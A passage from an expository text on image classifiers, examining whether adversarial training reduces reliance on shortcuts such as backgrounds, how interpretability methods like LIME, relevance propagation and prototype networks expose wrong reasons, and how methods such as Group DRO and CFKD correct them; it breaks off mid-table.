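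## Whether sensitivity to noise goes with reliance on irrelevant cues

If adversarial noise works because classifiers use the wrong features, classifiers that resist it should depend less on irrelevant cues such as grass, copyright tags and hospital markers. If it works only because many small changes add up, there is no particular reason to expect this. Researchers can check by training two networks of the same design on the same pictures, one normally and one with adversarial training, and comparing how much each relies on these cues.

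### How resisting noise can favour a shortcut

This invented example adapts a mathematical model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). Each picture shows one of two animals, labelled +1 and −1. The background is a single number, also +1 or −1, that matches the label in 90% of pictures. The animal covers 10,000 pixels, each with an average value of +0.01 for one animal and −0.01 for the other.

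Each pixel also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so a single pixel gives the right answer only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.003, so the average has the correct sign in about 99.96% of pictures.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.02 can move the object average from +0.01 to −0.01, which makes one animal look like the other. The same attack moves the background only from 1 to 0.98, which is still clearly positive.

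| Rule | Ordinary pictures | Under attack | New setting, where the background is unrelated to the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the object pixels | 99.96% | 0.04% | 99.96% |
| Background alone | 90% | 90% | 50% |

A classifier trained in the ordinary way relies more on the object than on the background. In a typical picture, the object pixels support the correct label by odds of more than 4 billion to 1, and the background pixels by at most 9 to 1. Adversarial training at this budget makes the classifier rely more on the background, and it then does no better than a coin toss in the new setting.

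No cleverer classifier can avoid this. After the attack, a +1 animal on its usual background looks exactly like an ordinary −1 animal on an unusual background, so any classifier that gets the first right gets the second wrong. The first kind makes up 90% of its class and the second only 10%, so each percentage point of error on ordinary pictures allows at most nine points of accuracy under attack. In general, if the strong cue matches the label in a share p of pictures, Tsipras and colleagues prove that

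$$\text{accuracy under attack}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{error on ordinary pictures}$$

A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary pictures can therefore score at most 9% under attack. The background rule scores 90% under attack, which is the best possible score.

Which cue is better depends on how much the attacker can change each value. If the limit is 0.005, the object average is still right about 95% of the time and remains the better cue. The background becomes the better cue at a limit of about 0.006. If the background were faint and the animal boldly marked, the result would reverse, and adversarial training would favour the animal. The example proves that resistance to noise can come from a shortcut, but only experiments can show whether this happens in photographs.

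### Tests with swapped backgrounds

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) compared 20 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same two designs, ResNet18 and ResNet50, all trained on ImageNet. Ten of the 20 were trained against attacks that limit the total change to the picture, and the other ten against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

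One test used ImageNet-9, a set of pictures in nine broad classes, in two versions with swapped backgrounds. The first version puts each object on a background from another picture of its own class. The second uses the background of a randomly chosen picture. The background gap is how much accuracy a network loses from the first version to the second, where the background is no longer informative.

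Nine of the ten networks trained with a total limit had larger gaps than the ordinary networks, as did five of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. The ResNet50 trained with the largest total limit lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

The researchers also used Waterbirds, a collection of composite images in which 95% of the training examples show land birds on land or water birds on water. They kept each network's internal features fixed, trained only a new final layer, and compared accuracy on birds with usual and unusual backgrounds. The accuracy gap was larger than the ordinary network's in all ten networks trained with a total limit and in six of the ten trained with a per-pixel limit. In both tests, the gaps mostly grew with the budget used in training.

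These results contradict the simple prediction that resisting noise makes a classifier depend less on shortcuts, but they don't show that adversarial training directly increases reliance on backgrounds. The adversarially trained networks were also worse at recognising objects, so they may have relied more on the background because they had lost better evidence. For example, a network that can no longer detect the fine details of a bird's plumage may classify the bird by the water behind it.

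Moayeri and colleagues tried to allow for the lower accuracy by using two more test sets. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet pictures with blur, random noise and similar damage, which affects objects and backgrounds alike. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Relative to their accuracy on ImageNet, the adversarially trained networks did about as well as ordinary ones on ImageNet-C but worse on ObjectNet. The researchers attribute the difference to the backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects, so a network that has trouble recognizing an upside-down chair would show the same pattern.

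Another experiment keeps the objects and backgrounds where they are and adds heavy random noise to one or the other. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, did this with RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes with the outline of each object marked. They measured relative foreground sensitivity:

$$\text{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

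Here a_bg is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā the average of the two. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the RFS is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. A higher score means the network depends more on the object. The denominator adjusts for differences in networks' overall robustness to noise.

Adversarially trained ResNets scored lowest of any group, and much lower than ordinary ResNets. This comparison is less open to the objection about accuracy, because every network classified at least 90% of the undamaged RIVAL10 pictures correctly. On average, heatmaps overlapped with the objects about equally for all the networks, so they did not show the difference found with noise.

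### Why the kind of attack matters

Moayeri and colleagues explain their results with a model that predicts a number y from a weighted sum of features. Some of the features determine y, and the others only tend to occur with them. The model's average squared error under the worst attack is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\right)\sigma_\theta^2+\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_q\right)^2$$

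The first quantity, σ_θ, is the typical size of the model's error without an attack. The second, ‖θ‖_q, measures the size of the weights, so adversarial training in effect penalises large weights. ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights if the attack has a limit on the total change, and the sum of the weights' absolute values if the limit applies to each input value separately.

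Suppose four features carry the same information. Putting a weight of 1 on one of them gives a penalty of 1 under either limit. Putting a weight of 0.25 on each reduces the penalty to 0.5 under the total limit but leaves it at 1 under the per-value limit. When the total change is limited, a model gains by also using background features, because the attacker has to divide the allowed change between them and the object. When each value has its own limit, the attacker can change the background without changing the object any less, so spreading the weight doesn't help.

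Background features can still help under a per-value limit if they are large compared with the budget, as in the invented example, where the background is ±1 and object pixels average ±0.01. But Moayeri and colleagues also found that some networks trained with a per-pixel limit, especially wider ones, had smaller background gaps than the ordinary network. Under the theory, such training can ignore a shortcut, but they acknowledge that the theory doesn't explain why the training would reduce an existing dependence on one.

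They also reversed the experiment by giving CIFAR-10 pictures a shortcut and training ordinary networks on them. Pictures from five of the classes usually had a red tint, and those from the other five a green tint. The more reliably the tint indicated the class, the better the networks did under attack, as long as the test pictures had the same tints. Performance improved up to four times as much under attack as it did on unattacked pictures. A shortcut can therefore protect a classifier against noise, at least when it is this strong and is also present in the test pictures.

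A later analysis, *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026), limits how far this conclusion extends. It studied a classifier with one reliable feature and one shortcut, varying how often the shortcut matched the label and how clearly each feature separated the two classes. Training on altered data increased dependence on the shortcut when the shortcut matched the label very often and was also the clearer feature. Training with small changes, limited for each input value, could reduce that dependence when the match was only moderate, or when the match was strong but the reliable feature was clearer.

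This fits the invented example, where the background is perfectly clear and the animal's pixels are very noisy. But Wang and colleagues tested their theory only on artificial data with two features, partly because nobody knows how to measure how clear a feature is in real photographs. Their result explains why the relationship between noise sensitivity and reliance on irrelevant cues could differ between image collections, but doesn't predict what it will be in a particular one.

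### Shapes and clearer gradients

Other experiments support the view that making a classifier resistant to noise leads it to rely on better cues. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* by Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) repeated the test with conflicting shapes and textures, such as a cat with elephant skin, on three network designs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 25% matched the shape for ordinary networks, compared with about 67% for adversarially trained ones. For ResNet-50, the figure rose from 22.2% to 70.4%.

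The researchers then removed one kind of cue from pictures that both versions of a network had labelled correctly. The table gives the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks on the altered pictures.

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into squares and shuffled | 58.0% | 34.5% |
| Reduced to pure black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% |
| Silhouettes only | 4.0% | 22.3% |
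| Blur, noise and other common damage | 56.9% | 48.8% |

The adversarially trained network did much better when only the shape remained and worse when the shape was removed. It also did worse on common kinds of image damage, so relying on shape didn't make it more reliable in general.

As a control, Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, stopped training an ordinary network early, so that its accuracy was as low as that of some adversarially trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet pictures repainted in other styles, this network kept 7.2% of its originally correct answers, about the same as a fully trained ordinary network. The adversarially trained networks kept between 15% and 21%. Their greater use of shape is therefore not just a side effect of lower accuracy.

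Adversarial training also makes the gradients clearer to people. Tsipras and colleagues displayed the gradient of the loss as a picture, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change affects the loss most. For ordinary networks this picture looks like static, but for adversarially trained ones it follows the edges of the object. The researchers also let attacks change images much more than in training. Images altered to fool the adversarially trained networks often looked like another class, while those altered to fool ordinary networks still looked like the original with noise added.

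Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, add that one can approximately rebuild a picture from the internal values of an adversarially trained network, which makes it easier to see which features the network has kept. However, the researchers judged that the gradients look more meaningful by inspecting examples themselves, and an edge in a gradient picture can also belong to the background, such as a fence behind a cow.

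The results on shapes and backgrounds are compatible, because adversarial training can make a network use an object's shape more than its texture and also depend more on the background. It removes features that are small compared with the perturbation budget and keeps large ones, whether or not they belong to the object. The effect is similar to looking at a meadow through frosted glass, which hides a cow's hair but not its outline or the green around it.

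Evidence from inside the networks gives some support to this explanation. Chen and colleagues found that their adversarially trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but not their ResNet-50, had smoother filters on average. Filters are the small patterns of weights that a network slides across a picture, and smoother ones let less fine noise through. They also found that individual units in adversarially trained networks responded more often to simple colours and textures than to whole objects, even though the networks' answers followed shape.

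Networks can also come to prefer shape without being trained on attacks. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, random noise and blur to the training pictures greatly reduces the preference for texture. Damaging the fine detail is enough to make the outline a better cue, so a network can change its preference without learning in any deeper sense what a cat is.

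### Whether the noise affects people

If the patterns in adversarial noise mean nothing to human vision, noise made to fool networks shouldn't push people towards the same wrong labels. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes than when the researchers added the same noise upside down, a control that makes the picture equally noisy. But the noise could change each pixel value by up to 32 out of 255, enough to be visible, and people had no time to look carefully.

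In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than chance, even when the changes were very small. But the question forced them to choose, and a slight preference doesn't mean they saw a cat, whereas the same noise can make a network confidently change its answer.

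In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a network had given to a misleading picture. People often guessed correctly, even for pictures that seemed to show nothing. But many of the pictures were bold artificial patterns rather than photographs with faint noise. People also usually chose from labels the researchers supplied, and someone could agree that a pattern of stripes is more like a school bus than a strawberry without thinking it looks like a bus.

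These studies suggest that some of the patterns networks use also weakly influence human vision, which counts against the idea that the patterns are wholly foreign to people. They don't show that people normally use these patterns to recognise objects, and the large difference in the strength of the effect between people and networks still needs an explanation.

### The cost in accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Moayeri and colleagues list the share of ImageNet pictures that three networks labelled correctly after training with different per-pixel budgets.

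| Budget in training | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | Wide ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 69.8% | 75.8% | 77.0% |
| 1/255 | 63.5% | 72.1% | 74.7% |
| 4/255 | 52.5% | 63.9% | 68.4% |
| 8/255 | 42.1% | 54.5% | 60.8% |

The panda's flipped label shows that fragile patterns can change a network's answer, but not that the network normally relies on them. The loss of accuracy after adversarial training bears on that second claim, because a network that made no use of fragile patterns should be just as accurate without them. Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks lose accuracy because adversarial training stops them from using patterns that help on ordinary pictures. In the invented example, this is the whole reason accuracy falls from 99.96% to 90%.

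But the loss of accuracy also varies with the size of the network, so it doesn't directly measure how much an ordinary ResNet50 depends on fragile patterns. At a budget of 8/255, the smallest of the three networks in the table loses about 28 percentage points and the largest about 16, although all three learned from the same pictures. Part of the loss must therefore come from how hard the training task is for a network of limited size. Tsipras and colleagues also found that adversarial training can improve accuracy when there are few training pictures, most clearly for handwritten digits. As they added more pictures, the advantage disappeared and accuracy eventually fell below that of ordinary training.

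Adversarial training also gives only partial protection. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Chen and colleagues correctly classified 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 36.1% of attacked ones, compared with 76.1% and 0.35% for the standard network. On the easier CIFAR-10 pictures, the adversarially trained network that Crawford and colleagues measured in 2026 still lost about 26 percentage points of accuracy under attack.

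### Larger training sets

More varied training data might reduce models' dependence on backgrounds. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues tested two kinds of model trained on more pictures than the usual ImageNet set. One kind, vision transformers trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k, depended more on the object than similar transformers trained on the usual set. But the transformers they were compared with had also been trained on heavily altered pictures, which the researchers suspect made them more sensitive to backgrounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more data.

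The other was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. It tended to depend less on the object than models trained on labels did, even though it was trained on far more pictures. Its training method also differed, so the result doesn't show that more data made it worse. Neither comparison shows that more training pictures are enough to remove the problem, and both involve models from 2022 or earlier.

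More recent work still treats the two faults as separate and unsolved. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) notes, citing two studies from 2020, that resistance to adversarial noise has not brought robustness to distribution shift. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes reliance on misleading cues as widely known and cites several studies in which backgrounds misled image classifiers.

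### What a noise test can detect

A noise test can't reliably detect shortcuts, one of the three senses of "wrong feature", because a classifier that relies on a large green background can still pass. A classifier that relies on a faint shortcut, such as traces of a hospital's image processing, might fail, but the failure wouldn't show where the pattern came from.

The test responds to both invisible predictive patterns and accidental quirks of a particular network, but a changed label alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

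One has to change the grass in the images to find out whether a classifier depends on it to recognize cows. Accuracy on the worst group, cows photographed on sand, measures this dependence directly, whereas accuracy under adversarial attack can rise while the dependence gets worse.

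## The case for trusting only a classifier whose reasons can be inspected

A classifier that uses a sound feature and one that uses a shortcut can have the same held-out accuracy, so a person who sees only the score can't tell them apart. Testing on other pictures can expose a shortcut, but someone first has to suspect it and collect pictures without it. Researchers had used the PASCAL VOC photographs for years before anyone noticed the text tags on the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that a classifier's input has far too many possible variations to test them all. So someone has to inspect the classifier's reasons, which may reveal a fault nobody thought to test for.

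Held-out accuracy can favour the worse classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, compared two programs that sort messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first learned from the original messages and scored 94.0% on held-out ones. The second learned from messages with many of the words that wouldn't help elsewhere removed, and it scored 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages, half about each subject, the first scored 57.3%, not far above guessing, and the second 69.0%.

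The first program relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages. Of those messages, 99% were in the atheism class. Anyone who saw the words the program relied on could tell something was wrong, even without the web pages.

People who accept this argument disagree about what to inspect. Some use post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, so that they can keep using the most accurate classifiers. Others want inherently interpretable models, whose decision steps people can read directly.

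### Switching off parts of a picture

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a post hoc method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It needs no access to the inside of the classifier. For a picture, it works like this:

1. Divide the picture into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, such as a patch of snow or part of a face.
2. Make many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of regions greyed out.
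3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to the label in question.
4. Give more weight to copies that still resemble the original.
5. Find the weighted sum of regions that best predicts the recorded probabilities, using at most K regions.
6. Display the regions that count in favour of the label.

Step 5 chooses the weights w that minimise

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

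Here x is the original picture and z is a copy. The list z′ has a 1 for each visible region and a 0 for each grey one, and f(z) is the classifier's probability for the label. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

Suppose a classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for a whole picture, 0.2 with the snow greyed out, 0.7 with the animal's face greyed out, and 0 with both greyed out. The best weights are then 0.7 for the snow and 0.2 for the face, so the explanation shows mainly snow.

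An explanation can also increase trust in a classifier that makes a mistake. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top prediction for a picture with an acoustic guitar. LIME marked the fretboard, which both kinds of guitar have, so the mistake looked reasonable.

The method can fail if the classifier combines regions in a more complicated way than a weighted sum. Suppose it outputs "wolf" only when both the snow and the face are visible. If all four versions of the picture count equally, the best weighted sum gives each region a weight of one third. The sum is then 0.33 for snow without a face, but the classifier gives 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest reporting how well the weighted sum fits.

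"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also notes that regions can't explain some features. If a classifier labels brown-tinted pictures "retro", no particular region is responsible. The hospital X-rays raise a similar problem. Zech and colleagues' network could recognise an NIH X-ray from any one of about 36 of its 49 regions. If LIME greyed out half the regions at random, many of those 36 would remain and the answer would hardly change, so no region would stand out. LIME is therefore better suited to finding a shortcut in one place, such as a tag, than traces of image processing across the whole picture.

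### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether explanations help people spot one. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They used an early layer of the Inception network to extract features from each photograph, then trained a logistic regression on those features to distinguish wolves from huskies. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

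The participants were graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them correct. The classifier had misclassified a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators decided whether each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

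| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

More than half of these trained students missed the snow at first, and almost all of them saw it after the explanations. But no comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The study also didn't include a good classifier, so trust might have fallen simply because explanations made people more suspicious. Ribeiro and colleagues call the sample small.

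Their experiment with the discussion-group messages did include a better classifier. They recruited people online who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning, and showed them explanations from both classifiers side by side. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants. The participants were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages, although the other one had higher held-out accuracy. But the experiment used text, and it is easier to see that "Posting" is irrelevant to religion than to judge a highlighted patch of lung.

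In practice, developers are often the ones inspecting explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users.

### From heatmaps to strategies

The heatmaps that exposed the tag on the horses came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's score for a label and works backwards, dividing the score among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. A unit i in one layer receives the relevance

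$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Here z_ij is the amount that unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of unit j. Each unit passes its relevance back to the units in the previous layer in proportion to how much each contributed to it.

Suppose the score for "horse" is 6, with one unit contributing 4 and a second unit contributing 2. If the first unit got three quarters of its input from pixel A and a quarter from pixel B, it passes back 3 to A and 1 to B. If the second unit got half its input from B and half from C, it passes back 1 to each. The heatmap shows 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, which add up to the original 6.

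A gradient shows how the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, whereas relevance propagation is meant to account for the score the network gave. But many other ways of dividing the score would also add up to 6, so the correct total doesn't prove that a heatmap is faithful to the network.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used heatmaps on a network that had learned to play a pinball computer game from the screen and scored better than people. As training went on, the heatmaps stopped marking the flippers. The network had learned a strategy that could not be inferred from its score. It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch, which would trigger the tilt penalty on a real pinball machine.

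Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps reliably, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them by program. SpRAy computes a heatmap for every picture of interest and shrinks them all to the same size. It then measures how similar they are. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give one common measure of the similarity between heatmaps h_i and h_j:

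$$s_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h_i-h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The program links each heatmap to those most similar to it, then looks for groups whose members are linked mostly to each other. If the heatmaps fell into four completely separate groups, a matrix computed from the links would have exactly four eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure) equal to zero. Real groups are usually connected by a few weak links, so researchers look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump to larger ones.

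SpRAy found the horse classifier's strategies based on the rider, the hurdles and the tag, and split the tag strategy by whether the picture was portrait or landscape. A person still has to decide which strategies are acceptable, because the program groups heatmaps without identifying which parts of a picture belong to the horse.

Heatmaps can also miss a network's sensitivity to an object's size or position or to a picture's overall colours, as Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*. Nor can they highlight something absent, such as a tag whose absence the network treats as evidence against "horse".

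### Rudin's objection to explanations

A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for one picture of a dog. One marks the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. People who see only the heatmap for the correct label may mistakenly think it explains the answer.

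Rudin also argues that no post hoc explanation can be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user doesn't know when. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the explanation uses the same features. For example, a program that predicts whether people will be arrested again may use their age and criminal record. If these are correlated with race, an explanation based on race could predict the program's answers well, even if the program never used race.

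This is a strong argument against treating an explanation as proof, but an imperfect explanation can still lead to a correct discovery. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps of the horse photographs to decide what to test, then got their evidence by editing the pictures.

That doesn't help someone who has to act on a single prediction without running such tests. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin therefore wants models that people can understand without a separate explanation. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. This rule would probably make black boxes very rare in these decisions.

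Rudin's best example uses a table of facts about people. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict new arrests, needs more than 130 pieces of information. According to Rudin, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. A judge can check the three rules and see what they leave out, such as the seriousness of the current crime.

### Models that compare parts or name concepts

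It is harder to write short rules for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin suggests that interpretable models for complex subjects could reason from earlier cases. A prototype network does this with pictures. During training, it stores a set of typical image parts, each of which people can view as a patch of a training picture. It then looks for similar parts in a new picture and adds up the evidence for each class c:

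$$s_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\,\max_p\,\mathrm{sim}(h_p,v_k)$$

Here h_p is the network's description of patch p, v_k is stored prototype k, and w_ck is the weight of that prototype for class c. The "max" selects the patch most similar to the prototype.

Suppose a classifier's prototypes for "cow" show a muzzle, a hoof and some grass, with weights of 2, 1 and 3. A new picture matches them with similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. Its score for "cow" is the weighted sum, 1.6 + 0.6 + 2.7 = 4.9, and more than half of it comes from the grass. A person can see this and remove the grass prototype.

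But a deep network still produces the descriptions that the classifier compares. If two patches both show a muzzle, the classifier may match them because of a faint pattern that people can't see rather than because of the muzzle. A reader can follow the addition but can't tell why the classifier judged the patches similar.

The reasons behind a concept bottleneck model's label can be read in words. The model first estimates a fixed list of concepts chosen by people, such as "has horns" and "has hooves", and then predicts the label from these estimates alone. If it has missed the horns, a user can correct that entry and see whether the label changes. Training normally requires people to label the concepts in many pictures, and the model may lose accuracy if the list leaves out something useful. The model may also estimate "has hooves" from the grass, in which case the listed reason would look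 sound even though the estimate relied on a shortcut.

Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018) objects that "interpretable" covers several things. It may mean that a person can work through the whole calculation, that each part has a meaning people understand, or that people understand how the training procedure behaves. It may also mean that a model with none of these properties comes with a useful explanation. Anyone can follow the steps of the logistic regression for handwritten 3s and 7s, but its weights don't look like anything recognizable. A concept bottleneck has meaningful entries, but nobody can follow how it computes them from the pixels.

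Rudin accepts that "interpretable" has no single definition and that its meaning depends on the field. Anyone who argues for trusting only interpretable models therefore needs to specify what people must be able to inspect. Being able to read only the classifier's last step isn't enough to rule out that it relies on the grass.

### The price in accuracy

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME partly because they thought using interpretable models meant losing accuracy, flexibility or efficiency. For example, a model with only 5 to 10 features may be useful in medicine but is unsuitable for text. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, simple and complex models often do about equally well.

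Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions considerably. The most accurate models they found used a few meaningful features.

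That evidence comes from tables of measurements rather than photographs. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

The dispute also depends on where people measure accuracy. In the cow and camel example, a model that could use only shape would score five percentage points lower on held-out pictures, but in the zoo it would score 90%, compared with 50% for the background rule. The cleaned text classifier likewise lost 5.4 points on held-out messages but gained 11.7 on web pages. Some of the accuracy that an interpretable model gives up may therefore come from shortcuts. If Rudin's rule compared models on held-out accuracy alone, it could allow a black box that scores higher because it relies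 on shortcuts, which is the fault the rule is meant to prevent.

### Reading features inside a network

Another approach leaves the classifier as it is and tries to read the features it has stored. This is difficult because superposition mixes the features together. A sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis used in 2025 to study attacks, tries to separate them by writing a layer's list of values h as a sum of learned directions d_k:

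$$h\approx b+\sum_k a_k\,d_k$$

Here b is a fixed starting point and a_k is the strength of feature k in the picture. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active for any one picture. Researchers name a feature, for example "grass", by looking at the pictures in which it is strongest. They can then remove the feature from the layer and check whether the network becomes less likely to output "cow".

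Unlike a concept bottleneck, this method doesn't require people to list the features in advance. It might also reveal a colour cast that covers the same pixels as the object, which an ordinary heatmap can't separate from the object itself. But the reconstruction is imperfect and could lose a feature that the network uses. The feature names are also guesses based on examples. A feature called "grass" may respond to anything green, and only further tests would show whether it does.

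### Removing a wrong reason

If inspection reveals a wrong reason, people may be able to correct it. This was fairly easy with the discussion-group messages. Ribeiro and colleagues showed people the words that the worse program relied on and asked which ones to delete. They ran three rounds of deletion and retraining, each with new participants, who took 3.6 minutes on average. The resulting programs did much better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen.

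A network for pictures has no list of words to delete from. Ross and colleagues proposed a method in 2017 called Right for the Right Reasons, in which a person marks the irrelevant parts of training pictures. In outline, training then minimises

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\sum_i m_i\,R_i^2$$

where R_i is the influence of pixel i on the answer, m_i is 1 for pixels marked irrelevant and 0 for the others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This suits a tag in the corner, but someone has to know about the tag and mark it. It doesn't suit a colour cast that lies over the object itself.

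Other methods divide the pictures into groups by label and misleading cue, for example cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Group DRO, short for "group distributionally robust optimization", trains for the group g on which the network does worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in g}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right]$$

This resembles the formula for adversarial training, but the worst case is now a group of real pictures instead of a pattern of noise. In practice, the program trains on all the groups and gives more weight to those with a large loss. It also has to discourage memorising, because a large network can memorise a few pictures of cows on sand.

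Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that the network has already learned the animal's shape but gives the background too much weight. The method keeps the network's features and retrains only the final layer, using a set with the same number of pictures from each group. If only eight pictures show cows on sand, that set can contain only eight from each group.

The methods P-ClArC and RR-ClArC look for the misleading cue in the network's internal values. One way to find it is to take pictures of a single class and subtract the average values for pictures without the cue from the average values for pictures with it. The difference is a direction that represents the cue. P-ClArC sets every picture to the same position along this direction, so that later layers can't use the cue. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to changes along the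 direction.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) creates new training pictures by using a generative model to change each picture just enough for the classifier to change its answer. An adversarial example also changes the classifier's answer, but in CFKD the change must be visible and the result must look like a real picture. A teacher, possibly a human expert, then judges whether the correct label has really changed. If a classifier for blond hair changes its answer when a blond woman becomes a blond man, it has been using gender. CFKD adds the new picture to the training set with the label "blond", and the classifier learns from it.

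CFKD needs no group labels, and the teacher doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance. But it depends on the generative model to produce realistic pictures and on the teacher to judge them correctly.

### How well the corrections work

Delzer and Bender compared all of these methods except the pixel penalty on ResNet-18 networks. They chose five tasks, each with one misleading cue:

| Collection | Task | Misleading cue |
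|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How solid a watermark is |
| Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colouring that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four collections. In one version, the cue matches the label in 98% of the pictures of both classes. In the other, the cue's values are evenly split in one class, while 98% of the pictures in the other class share the same value. Each version has 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures for choosing between models, so the smallest groups have only 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures. They used Follicles, a real collection of 1,507 pictures,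 unchanged.

Before correction, the networks classified 77.5% to 99.0% of the validation pictures correctly, which had the same misleading cues, but their worst-group accuracy on the test pictures was only 1.0% to 48.1%. The test sets were large except for Follicles, which had only about 150 test pictures. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) after each correction, with true group labels supplied to the methods that need them.

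| Collection | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
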